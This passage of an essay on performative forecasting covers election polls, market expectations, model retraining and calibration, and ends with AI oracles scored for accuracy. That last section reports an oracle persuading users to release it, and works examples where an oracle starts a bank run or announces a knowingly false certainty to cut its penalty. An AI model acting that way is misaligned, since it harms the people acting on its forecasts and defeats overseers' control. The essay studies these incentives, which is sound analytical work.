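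That would have been enough to matter in Michigan, which Clinton lost by 0.2 points, but field experiments give mixed support for such effects. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed Americans different polls, some pointing to a close race and others not. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was. But Westwood and colleagues report that postcards about closeness did not change turnout in this study or another. Telephone calls did, perhaps because some people may not have read the postcards.

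### The pivotal-voter model

The standard theory of turnout gives a reason to expect the leading side to lose more voters. A pivotal vote is one that changes the result. In a version by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, a person votes if

pB + D > C,

where p is the probability that the vote is pivotal, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting. A poll showing a one-sided race lowers p for everyone, so turnout falls. But p can fall by different amounts on the two sides.

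A three-person election shows why. Two people support A and one supports B, and everybody knows this. Nobody feels any duty to vote. Each person knows only their own burden of voting, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of winning. A coin toss settles a tie, so a vote that changes the outcome is worth half a win, because it turns a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory.

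1. An A supporter's vote is wasted if the other A supporter votes and the B supporter stays at home.
2. The B supporter's vote is wasted only if both A supporters vote.
3. In equilibrium, each A supporter votes with a probability of about 39 percent and the B supporter with a probability of about 42 percent.
4. At those rates, an A supporter's vote is wasted 22 percent of the time and the B supporter's 15 percent of the time. The B supporter therefore has more reason to vote.

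Supporters of the larger side are tempted to leave the voting to one another. This produces an underdog effect, although the larger side still gets more votes on average.

Laboratory elections do not reliably show this. *Bandwagons in Costly Elections* contrasts Levine and Palfrey (2007), who found the underdog effect, with Agranov and colleagues (2018), who found that supporters of the expected winner abstained less. It offers loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, as an explanation. People who expect to win would feel a defeat more sharply and so have an extra reason to vote. In the paper's model, this produces a bandwagon effect whenever the race is close enough. Morton and colleagues note that some people may also simply enjoy voting for a winner.

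The model's calculations describe people's behavior poorly. In Westwood and colleagues' game, a player interested only in money should have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25 percent, which was true only when the odds were almost exactly even. Players instead voted a little less often as the odds moved away from even. In a national election, the chance of casting the deciding vote is close to zero whatever the polls show, so most voters must have some other reason to vote, and a poll may do little to change it.

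### Prediction markets in 2026

Many more voters now see win probabilities because of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a report by the research group ACDC, found markets on 460 of the 470 seats up for election in the US Congress in November 2026. In 2024, the platform Kalshi covered 9 percent of races and its rival Polymarket covered 16 percent.

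In the Maine Senate race, a poll had the Democrat ahead by 49 percent to 46, while Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68 percent chance of winning, according to Tufts Now's *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling?* (2026). Both numbers could be right, but if people misread probabilities as they did in the Senate experiment, they would mistake the market price for a much bigger lead. Election officials planned to explain to voters that odds are not polls, according to Fortune (2026). Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raises the concern that long odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, but does not measure this effect.

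Forecasts also influence other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 midterms, an error briefly led FiveThirtyEight to give the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues found that the odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 percent at about the same time. In 2026 a 21-year-old man published fake polls to see how fast they would spread (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). He said he was not trying to profit, but someone else could use the same trick to move a market. Small markets are probably the easiest targets, and ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that most 2026 midterm markets had little trading.

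An experiment that shows people one isolated poll misses these indirect effects. None of the experiments described here tested forecasts from AI chatbots either.

### What the slopes mean for a correct forecast

The formula for adjusting a poll gives a correct public forecast for each slope. The table's last column shows these forecasts for a two-candidate race in which the correct private forecast for the leader is 52 percent and voters treat 50 percent as neutral.

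| Experiment | Difference between polls (points) | Difference in support (points) | Slope | Correct public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all three policies | 60 | 8.1 | 0.14 | 52.3% |
| US, free trade only | 60 | 13.5 | 0.23 | 52.6% |
| Denmark, Social Democrats | 10 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 54.7% |
| Denmark, Conservatives | 4 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

The Danish rows would apply only if every voter had just read the same article. For a whole electorate, a slope of about 0.1 seems a fair guess, since it is close to the American estimate and to the Danish one after allowing for people who never see the poll. This guess is based on survey answers, and turnout effects could push the true figure below zero.

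With a slope of 0.1, a private forecast of 52 percent becomes a correct public forecast of about 52.2 percent. A pollster who ignores the effect and publishes 52 misses by 0.2 points. Ordinary polling errors are many times larger. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that polls' total error is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report.

### Could either candidate's victory be a correct forecast?

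Forecasts of 48 percent and 52 percent could both be correct for the same candidate only if the slope between them averaged 1. With a slope of 0.1, publishing 52 instead of 48 would raise her vote by only 0.4 points. None of the slopes in the table reaches 1, though the sampling error in the Danish experiment is too large to rule it out. The French exit-poll estimate is above 1, but it is too unreliable to count.

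The curve can be steep over a short stretch even if its average slope is low. Even then, two correct forecasts can't differ by more than the total amount forecasts can move the vote. In the American experiment, raising the published figure from 20 to 80 percent moved support by 8.1 points. If support never falls as the published figure rises, any two correct forecasts in that range are at most 8.1 points apart, so they could predict different winners only in a fairly close race.

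A forecaster who names a winner without giving a percentage needs much less influence to make either forecast correct. Suppose A would get 50.2 percent without a forecast, and being named the winner gains a candidate half a point. A then gets 50.7 percent if the forecaster names A and 49.7 percent if the forecaster names B. Either forecast would be correct, but only because the race is within half a point of a tie.

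Forecasts have more scope to change who wins when there are three candidates, because several different forecasts can each be correct. Suppose 30 percent of voters prefer A, 30 percent prefer B and 40 percent prefer C, and the supporters of A and B both want to keep C out. If a forecast puts B third, half of B's supporters switch to A, and if it puts A third, half of A's supporters switch to B. Then "A 45, B 15, C 40" is a correct forecast, and so is "A 15, B 45, C 40". If nobody switches in a tie, "A 30, B 30, C 40" is also correct, and C wins.

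For A or B to win in this example, more than a third of the third-placed candidate's supporters have to switch. That is well above the 22.1 percent of Poles who left the smaller parties for any reason. But Poland's proportional system gives small parties seats, so its voters have less reason to abandon them than voters in a contest with a single winner.

Polls probably also have strong effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party loyalty because the candidates all belong to the same party. The free trade result suggests that people follow polls more readily in that situation. Morton and colleagues cite research showing that candidates who do well in the first American primaries gain votes in later ones. They also describe Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra's study of California's 2008 presidential primary. Barack Obama, the front-runner at the time, did worse in precincts where everyone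 had to vote by mail than in precincts where people could wait until election day. This fits a bandwagon effect, but it doesn't show that the slope exceeded 1.

Forecasts may also affect votes through donations. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) lists fundraising among the things that inaccurate polls have affected. If donors give only to candidates who seem able to win, a small change in a forecast could move many of them at once, as a small change in expected withdrawals does with a bank's depositors. A weak candidate might then raise too little money because forecasters expected her to lose, and lose partly for that reason. The slope for donations could exceed 1 even if few voters look at polls.

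## When no correct forecast exists, and how one can be found when it does

When all the commuters abandoned the tunnel at the same forecast, no announcement could be correct. The same happens if a radio station forecasts what share of a crowd-hating town will go to the beach, and the whole town goes if the forecast is below 50 percent but stays at home otherwise. With shares written as fractions,

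R(P) = 1 if P is below 0.5, and R(P) = 0 if P is 0.5 or above.

R has no fixed point, and even the best forecast, 0.5, misses by half the town.

Only a downward jump across the diagonal, the line where the outcome equals the forecast, can rule out a correct forecast. Even then, as with whole votes, some forecast misses by no more than about half the jump.

Harel (2026) argues in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that the 1954 theorem often fails to apply because real reactions are discontinuous. Besides whole votes, Harel's main example is retail prices. Many shoppers will pay $39.99 but resist paying $40, so demand drops suddenly at that price. Harel concludes that correct public prediction might be impossible in many such cases. But if the drop in demand moves the market price by $1, the best forecast is at most about 50 cents out, which few forecasters would call a failure.

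### People who want the forecast to fail

Harel's clearest case of impossibility is a public that sets out to prove the forecaster wrong. Whatever value the forecaster publishes, an opponent who controls the outcome then picks a different one, so the forecast is never correct. Grunberg and Modigliani considered this case in 1954. They compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and thought the case had little practical importance.

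Harel disagrees, and gives the example of wheat growers who want the government to raise a controlled price. A ministry economist forecasts how much they will produce at that price. They produce less, accepting a loss this season, so that the forecast fails and the price looks too low. Harel suggests that this may cause some of the shortages that follow price controls, but adds that firms would hide what they were doing. The shortages are weak evidence for this, since a low price discourages production even if no grower has heard of the forecast. The growers would also have to act together, because one farm has little effect on the national harvest.

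An opponent who makes every forecast wrong must react discontinuously somewhere. The outcome has to be higher than the forecast when the forecast is the lowest possible, and lower when it is the highest, so the opponent must switch from overshooting to undershooting somewhere in between. The jump can be small, though, because the opponent can make every forecast wrong by only one percentage point.

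Harel also discusses reactions that nobody could have foreseen. For example, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer who hears this invents a way to deflect it. Harel argues that a correct public prediction is never possible in such cases because the forecaster cannot define R.

This confuses whether a correct forecast exists with whether the forecaster can find it. If engineers work only after a warning, both yes-or-no forecasts fail, because predicting a hit leads to a miss and predicting a miss leads to a hit. But a probability could still be correct. Suppose that announcing a probability P of a hit gives engineers a 0.8P chance of finding a solution in time. The probability of a hit is then 1 − 0.8P, so announcing about 56 percent would be correct. The forecaster may have no way of estimating the 0.8, but that lack of knowledge affects private predictions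 too. Harel accepts that people also invent things without hearing a forecast.

### Forecasts that rely on market data

A correct forecast can fail to exist even if everybody's demand is smooth and nobody wants the forecaster to fail. Jordan extended Grunberg and Modigliani's research to an economy where people trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct prediction has to give the right probabilities, given the data, but not the exact outcome. He showed that a public prediction of this kind may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

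Market data depend on what people have already inferred from them. In an invented fuel market, a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south. Buyers in the region it hits want 80 − p units of fuel at price p, and buyers in the other region want 60 − p. There are 40 units for sale. Northern buyers know which region the storm will hit, but southern buyers can only try to work it out from the price. If they can't tell, they want 70 − p units, halfway between the two amounts.

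| | Price if the storm hits the north | Price if it hits the south |
|---|---|---|
| Southern buyers know where it will hit | 50 | 50 |
| Southern buyers don't know | 55 | 45 |

No rule for reading the price is correct in this example. If a forecaster publishes the rule that a price of 55 means a northern storm and a price of 45 a southern one, southern buyers who believe it know where the storm will hit, so the price becomes 50 either way and the rule is useless. If the forecaster instead says that the price reveals nothing about the storm, southern buyers go back to demanding 70 − p, and the price is again 55 or 45 depending on where the storm will hit.

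Although demand in this market is smooth, a jump in the buyer's information prevents a fixed point. A buyer who knows the two prices can tell them apart however close they are, but learns nothing from the price when they are exactly equal.

*Admissible market data structures* (Jordan, 1982) identifies which data avoid the problem in every economy of this type. If traders base their expectations on market data that vary at all, they must observe at least the price and their own trade. The price alone is not enough, nor is the price together with the volume of trade.

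The fuel market illustrates both findings. The total volume is 40 units wherever the storm goes, so it doesn't help predict the storm's location. But southern buyers who know where the storm will hit buy 10 units when it hits the north and 30 when it hits the south. The rule "a price of 50 and purchases of 10 mean a northern storm" is therefore correct. This forecast is odd because the buyers need it to decide how much to buy, but must know how much they are buying to apply it.

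They could also ignore market data. A forecaster who always says the storm is equally likely to hit either region is statistically correct, as long as buyers don't look at the price. Jordan (1977), in *Expectations equilibrium and informational efficiency for stochastic environments*, had already found that a summary that leaves out some of the information in a competitive market works in every economy only if it never varies.

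In some market models, a correct rule is missing only by coincidence. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, studied a model of asset trading in which traders' initial information can take only a finite number of forms. He proved that there is generically, meaning except in cases of exact coincidence, an equilibrium in which everyone can infer all of that information from prices. In the fuel market, the coincidence is that total demand is the same for both storms. If northern buyers wanted 82 − p units in a northern storm, the fully informed prices would be 51 and 50, and buyers could tell the storms apart. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, review similar results for other smooth economies. Those results need extra assumptions about the number of dimensions involved.

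Jordan's result therefore counts strongly against any claim that a correct forecast always exists, but less strongly against Grunberg and Modigliani's claim that one normally does. Radner's solution has a weakness too, since it relies on buyers drawing a firm conclusion from a very small price difference. If southern buyers misread prices slightly, their beliefs would change gradually as the two prices moved apart, and the original fuel market would have a correct rule after all. The prices would differ just enough for buyers to guess the storm's direction some of the time.

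### From existence to a procedure

When a correct forecast does exist, the forecaster still has to find it. For a single quantity, there is a simple method that works even when repeated correction fails. In the crop market where corrections grew instead of shrinking, R(P) = 76 − 1.2P. The forecaster doesn't know this formula but can publish a forecast each season and see whether the price comes out above or below it. He starts in the middle of the range and keeps halving the part that can still contain the answer:

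| Season | Forecast | Price | Next forecast should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16 | lower |
| 2 | 25 | 46 | higher |
| 3 | 37.5 | 31 | lower |
| 4 | 31.25 | 38.5 | higher |
| 5 | 34.375 | 34.75 | higher |
| 6 | 35.94 | 32.9 | lower |

After six seasons he knows that the correct forecast lies between 34.4 and 35.9 (it is about 34.5). The method requires R to be continuous and to stay the same from season to season, so it would fail if suppliers trusted him less after his first few mistakes. At the beach, the method would close in on 0.5, but the error would never fall below half the town, and from this the station could infer that it had found a jump.

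Halving doesn't extend easily to forecasts of several quantities. Velupillai complained that economists prove a solution exists before looking for a procedure to find it, and in the theory of computation there are cases where a solution exists but no such procedure does. In 1963 the Soviet mathematician V. P. Orevkov constructed a computable function from a square into itself that has no computable fixed point. If this function described the reaction to a pair of forecasts, a computer could work out the reaction to any pair, and a correct pair would exist, but no program could calculate a correct pair to whatever accuracy we wanted. A program could still find pairs whose predicted and actual values were as close as we liked, so the result limits useful forecasts less than exact ones.

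Spear (1989), in *Learning Rational Expectations under Computability Constraints*, asked whether people with limited reasoning could learn a correct forecasting rule when every such rule must be one a computer could follow. The answer depends on whether they can see the state of nature, meaning the outside circumstances that affect prices, such as the weather.

If people can see the state of the economy perfectly, they can learn the correct forecasting rule in a broad class of economies. The basic idea is to list the possible rules, use the first one that fits everything seen so far, and move down the list whenever a new observation contradicts it. If they can't see the state perfectly, Spear used a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that they cannot learn the correct rule. Learning is harder in this case because, for example, a farmer who sees a price of 60 but not the weather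 can't tell whether that price contradicts a rule that gives 60 in dry years and 40 in wet ones. Impossibility proofs of this sort usually concern methods that must work in every case, so particular economies may still be easy to learn.

### Retraining a model on its own effects

Companies that use machine learning handle changing data by fitting a model to recent data, putting it into use, collecting new data and fitting it again. In the 2020 paper that founded the study of performative prediction, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt asked when this routine converges on a stable model if the model itself changes the data.

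Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the data that people produce when θ is in use, and L(θ, D) for the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on data D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define two ways in which a model can be a good one:

- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ has produced: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(θ)) for every model φ.
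- A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(φ)) for every φ.

Suppose a delivery app shows all its customers the same predicted time, θ minutes. Half the orders come from a nearby district and always take 10 minutes. The other half come from a distant district and take 50 − 0.5θ minutes, because a longer predicted time attracts extra couriers there. If the company measures loss by squared error, the best prediction for the delivery times that result from showing θ is their average, 30 − 0.25θ.

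The stable prediction is 24 minutes. Distant orders then take 38 minutes, the average over all orders is 24, and the mean squared error is 14², or 196. The optimal prediction is about 26.2 minutes. Orders then take 23.5 minutes on average, so the prediction is too long, but it attracts more couriers, which narrows the gap between the districts and lowers the mean squared error to about 188.5.

The company can check whether 24 is stable by refitting the model and seeing if it still gives 24, but it can't check whether 24 is optimal, because it can't tell from data collected while the app showed 24 how long deliveries would take if the app showed 26. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

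The 2020 paper's main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The shift is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one set of data into the other. Adding a minute to the app's prediction shortens half the orders by half a minute, so ε is 0.25.
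- γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope of the loss must rise by at least γ for each unit that the model moves away from its best value.
- β is the most that this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a stable model from any starting point, and there is only one such model. The proof compares what retraining does to two different models:

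1. Suppose the two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. The average slope of the loss, at any given model, therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. Retraining on either set picks the model where the slope is zero. The model picked from the second set therefore has a slope of at most βεd on the first.
4. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart.
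5. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together by at least that factor. Applied to a model and its own successor, this means that the steps keep shrinking and the sequence converges. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both where they were.

For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so each round of retraining the app should divide the prediction's distance from 24 minutes by four. Starting from a prediction of 10 minutes, the successive models predict 27.5, 23.1, 24.2, 23.9 and 24.0. If the couriers' reaction to each extra minute in the prediction shortened distant deliveries by three minutes, ε would be 1.5 and retraining would move the predictions away from the stable one. The 2020 paper showed that retraining can also fail to converge if either of the conditions on the loss is not met.

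The company has to put each retrained model into use to see its effect, which may be expensive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner borrow Grunberg and Modigliani's terms to distinguish public updates, which go into use, from private ones, which the company makes offline. Publishing every update works well if predictions have little influence, but if they have a lot, it is usually quicker to collect more data and improve the model privately between releases.

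The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. That would not hold for the crop suppliers, who may trust a forecaster less after a public mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention later work that allows for lost trust.

### Forecasts that are right on average

The retraining theorem doesn't cover sudden jumps, which are common when people act on a cut-off. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help, and so change what happens to the student.

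Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even if R jumps, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range. But "accurate" here means calibrated, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average over many cases and not in each one. The forecaster chooses a list of tests. Each test gives every forecast P a weight c(P), and the forecaster passes if the average of

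c(P) × (outcome − P)

is close to zero. With c(P) = 1, the test checks only whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. With c(P) = P, it gives high forecasts more weight, so low forecasts that are too low can no longer make up for high forecasts that are too high. Tests can also use facts about each case, such as a student's age or past grades.

Perdomo regards the first of these tests as the guarantee that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon sought in 1954. It is a very weak guarantee. Suppose the radio station alternates daily between forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent. Nobody goes to the beach when it announces 100 percent, and everybody goes when it announces 0 percent. The average forecast and the average attendance are both 50 percent, so the station passes the test, although every forecast is as wrong as possible.

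Adding the second test rules this out. The station can pass both tests by using K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. The station keeps two running totals. A is the sum of its past errors (outcome minus forecast), and B is the sum of each error multiplied by its forecast. Each day the station announces the P at which A + PB = 0. If there isn't exactly one such P between 0 and 1, it announces 1 when A + B is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

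At the beach, the first five forecasts are 100, 0, 0, 100 and 0 percent. A is then 1 and B is −2, so the sixth forecast is 50 percent. The next four are about 22, 62, 27 and 62 percent. The high and low forecasts gradually approach 50 percent, and after 1,000 days the station alternates between roughly 48 and 52 percent.

The proof treats A and B as the coordinates of an arrow's tip. Each day the algorithm picks a forecast whose error cannot push the arrow further in the direction it already points, whatever the outcome. The square of the arrow's length therefore grows by at most 2 a day, and after T days neither total can exceed √(2T). For 1,000 days that is about 45, or an average of 0.045 per day. The proof holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so the algorithm also passes its tests against Harel's hostile public. Harel is right that no single forecast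 can succeed against such a public, but the forecasts can still match the outcomes on average, as Perdomo says.

Perdomo turns this record into a rule for future use by having the forecaster pick a past day at random and announce that day's forecast. This works only if people keep reacting in the same way. With two tests and 95 percent confidence, his formula limits the error on each test to about 9 percentage points after 10,000 observations and about 0.9 points after a million. The actual errors may be much smaller.

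### Calibrated but uninformative

The beach is either full or empty on any given day, but a newcomer who read the station's later forecasts would expect about half the town there every day. The forecasts hardly change, and the small changes are in the wrong direction, since the station forecasts 48 percent before a full beach and 52 percent before an empty one.

A stricter test that used only the days with forecasts below 50 percent would expose this, because attendance on those days was always 100 percent. Perdomo writes in his introduction that calibrated forecasts of this sort pass every bounded test, but his proof covers only tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast. These tests give forecasts of 48 and 52 percent nearly the same weight, so the errors on the two kinds of day nearly cancel out.

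No method could pass the stricter tests at the beach. Every forecast below 50 percent is at least 50 points too low, and every other forecast is at least 50 points too high. One of these groups must contain at least half the days. If we test each group separately by averaging its errors over all the days, counting the other group's errors as zero, at least one average is 25 points or more from zero.

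Perdomo's own example shows that calibration can also be a poor goal when better forecasts are available. An event happens with probability P + 0.01 if the forecast P is 0.5 or less, and with probability P − 0.01 if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but each is off by only one percentage point. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 and a number just above it in equal proportions is calibrated on average and passes every continuous test. The event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation. The mean squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst possible here. Announcing 0 would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1 percent of the time.

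The forecast of 0 does better because it leaves almost no uncertainty, not because it contains any information about when the event will happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The mixed forecast is still performatively stable, since no other forecast would do better on the data that the mixed forecast produces. Steering wouldn't help in the beach example, because no forecast there has a squared error below 0.25.

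### What each method needs to know

The 1954 proofs assume only that R is continuous and outcomes are bounded, but a forecaster would have to know R to solve R(P) = P. The later methods use data instead, and each requires different assumptions about R.

| Method | What R must be like | What the forecaster must know or observe | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving R(P) = P | Any R with a fixed point | R itself | An exactly correct forecast |
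| Repeated halving | Continuous, unchanging, for a single quantity | Whether each published forecast was too high or too low | A nearly correct forecast |
| Retraining | Sensitivity below γ/β, with a suitable loss | The data that each model produces | The only stable model |
| Perdomo's method | Outcomes within fixed limits | Many past forecasts and their outcomes | A random mix of forecasts, calibrated on average |

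Retraining needs much stronger assumptions about R than the 1954 theorem does, but it provides a procedure for finding a stable model, and it works even if the model is too simple to predict everyone correctly in private. Its condition guarantees a single stable model, so it can't cover cases like the bank run, which has two correct forecasts.

Perdomo's method assumes the least about R but needs the most data. That suits a school system that makes predictions about thousands of students every year. An election forecaster gets one result every few years, and a bank may face only one run. In those cases, matching outcomes on average over thousands of forecasts is little help, and the forecaster still needs to know how people will react this time.

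## What an AI oracle scored for accuracy would choose to announce

When several forecasts would be correct, a forecaster who knows all of them has to pick one. In a 1954 passage reproduced by *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online collection of cases, Simon wrote that his election model always has a correct forecast that leaves the winner unchanged, but may also have others that change who wins. A human pollster might refuse to publish a forecast that changes the winner, but an AI system would not refuse unless its designers built it to, and the obvious goal to give a forecasting system is accuracy.

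Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This limit was meant to make a very capable system safer, but they found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that a perfectly confined oracle still affects the world through its answers. Their main fear was that it would talk its users into releasing it. They also gave the example of a forecast that a share will rise, which comes true because investors read it and buy. An oracle that can make an unlikely event likely by predicting it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it."

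In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, a forecasting system built for accuracy ends up interfering with the world. The narrator comes to fear a future of permanent oppression, because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" (quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*). Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein later argued more formally that an oracle judged by its accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. The strength and direction of that incentive depend on how accuracy is measured.

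### How proper scoring rules reward honesty

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of "30 percent" was right. Designers therefore grade probability forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. If p is the reported probability of an event, two common rules are:

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
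| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier rule in 1950. The log rule is also the standard measure of error in training large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

Suppose the oracle believes that the event has probability q, and nothing it reports can change q. Its expected Brier penalty is

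q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. The second term doesn't contain p, so the oracle can't change it by changing its report. The best report is therefore the honest one, q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

The log rule is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q.

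Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome, so it is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p, and does best by announcing a zero chance of rain.

If the forecast is of a quantity, such as a company's profit, squared error works like the Brier rule. The best report is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and the remaining expected penalty is the variance of the quantity.

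The argument for honesty depends on q staying fixed. The unavoidable part of the Brier penalty, q(1 − q), is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90 percent chance and zero for a certainty. When the report can change q, the oracle can lower its penalty both by reporting accurately and by making the outcome more certain.

### Two honest answers about a strained bank

Suppose the depositors of a strained bank follow an oracle's announcements. If it announces a 0.30 probability of failure, some of them withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.30. If it announces 0.95, nearly all of them withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Both forecasts are fixed points, so both are honest in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense that a forecast matches what the oracle believes after announcing it.

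The expected log penalties are

announcing 0.30: −0.30 ln 0.30 − 0.70 ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61

announcing 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

An oracle that minimises its expected penalty will announce 0.95 and start the run. Of a thousand such banks, about 950 would fail instead of 300. The Brier rule leads to the same choice, because the expected penalty is about 0.05 for announcing 0.95 and 0.21 for announcing 0.30.

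The Brier and log rules treat an event and its opposite alike, so an oracle scored by either rule chooses among honest answers only by how close they are to certainty. If the calmer fixed point were 0.02 instead of 0.30, its log penalty would be about 0.10, and the same oracle would announce it and keep the depositors calm. In Diamond's example, both correct forecasts are certain to come true, so they tie with a penalty of zero.

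When there are three or more fixed points, the expected penalty under a strictly proper rule is always smallest at either the lowest or the highest. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. The penalty for honest reporting at each probability is the lowest value on any of these lines. This makes its curve bulge upwards, so a fixed point in the middle can't have a lower penalty than both of its neighbours.

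### Rewards that favour other outcomes

Designers can change which fixed point scores highest without making the scoring rule improper by adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the report. If the oracle can't influence the outcome, this amount is the same whatever it reports, so honest reporting remains optimal.

Suppose the Brier rule also adds a penalty of 1 whenever the bank fails. Announcing 0.30 now has an expected penalty of 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.51, and announcing 0.95 has one of about 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.00, so the oracle announces 0.30. But somebody had to decide that bank failures are bad, and by how much. Hudson and Treutlein warn that making an oracle choose the fixed point that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying good goals for an AI, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

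An oracle's reward also includes an outcome-dependent amount when it is earned by improving on an existing forecast, as a prediction market trader's is. The reward is then the market's penalty minus the oracle's own. If the strained bank's depositors follow the oracle, it does best by overturning the market's forecast. Suppose the market gives the bank a 0.30 chance of failing. Repeating 0.30 earns nothing, while announcing 0.95 earns an expected 0.96 under the log rule. If the market's forecast is 0.95 instead, repeating it earns nothing and announcing 0.30 earns an expected reward of about 1.50.

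Demski's story includes this incentive too, because a trader who can cause an unlikely event profits by betting on it first. Rewarding accuracy favours predictable outcomes when the penalty depends only on the oracle's own forecast and treats the outcomes alike, but rewarding the oracle for beating other forecasters can favour surprising ones.

### Forecasts that change people's plans

The fixed point with the best score may be far from what would have happened without a forecast. *Predicting perverse donors* imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million but asks the recipient to predict the gift, which can be anything from zero to £2 million. If the donor always tries to give £1 less than predicted, the only correct prediction is zero. If the donor always tries to give £1 more, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The original £1 million has no effect on either answer.

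According to the essay, nobody behaves like this donor, and most real forecasts only nudge people who were already close to a decision. Its more plausible example is a company with a yearly profit of about $100,000. If a trusted AI predicts a profit of zero, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may cancel everything else and stake the company on the one risky project that could earn that much.

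Scoring by squared error would favour the forecast of zero profit. A closed company is certain to earn nothing, so that forecast would incur no penalty, whereas even the best honest forecast for an open company has some expected error because its profit varies from year to year.

Accuracy can also conflict with usefulness when a forecast is self-defeating. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, it helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. A scoring rule can compare the forecast only with the cases that occurred, which is unfair because the forecast assumed no further intervention. An oracle scored this way that expected such a response would have had a reason not to publish the warning.

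### When the best score requires a wrong answer

In all these examples, the oracle told the truth about what would follow its announcement. It may score even higher by announcing something it knows to be false.

Suppose a new payment service will reach a million users with probability

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

after the oracle reports p, because a confident forecast attracts customers. The only fixed point is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. To find the report with the lowest Brier penalty, write q for R(p) and multiply out the expected penalty, which gives q − 2qp + p². Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for q gives

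0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The penalty falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 1. The oracle announces that success is certain, although it correctly predicts that the probability will be only 0.8.

| Report | Probability after the report | Cost of misreporting | Unavoidable part | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
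| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

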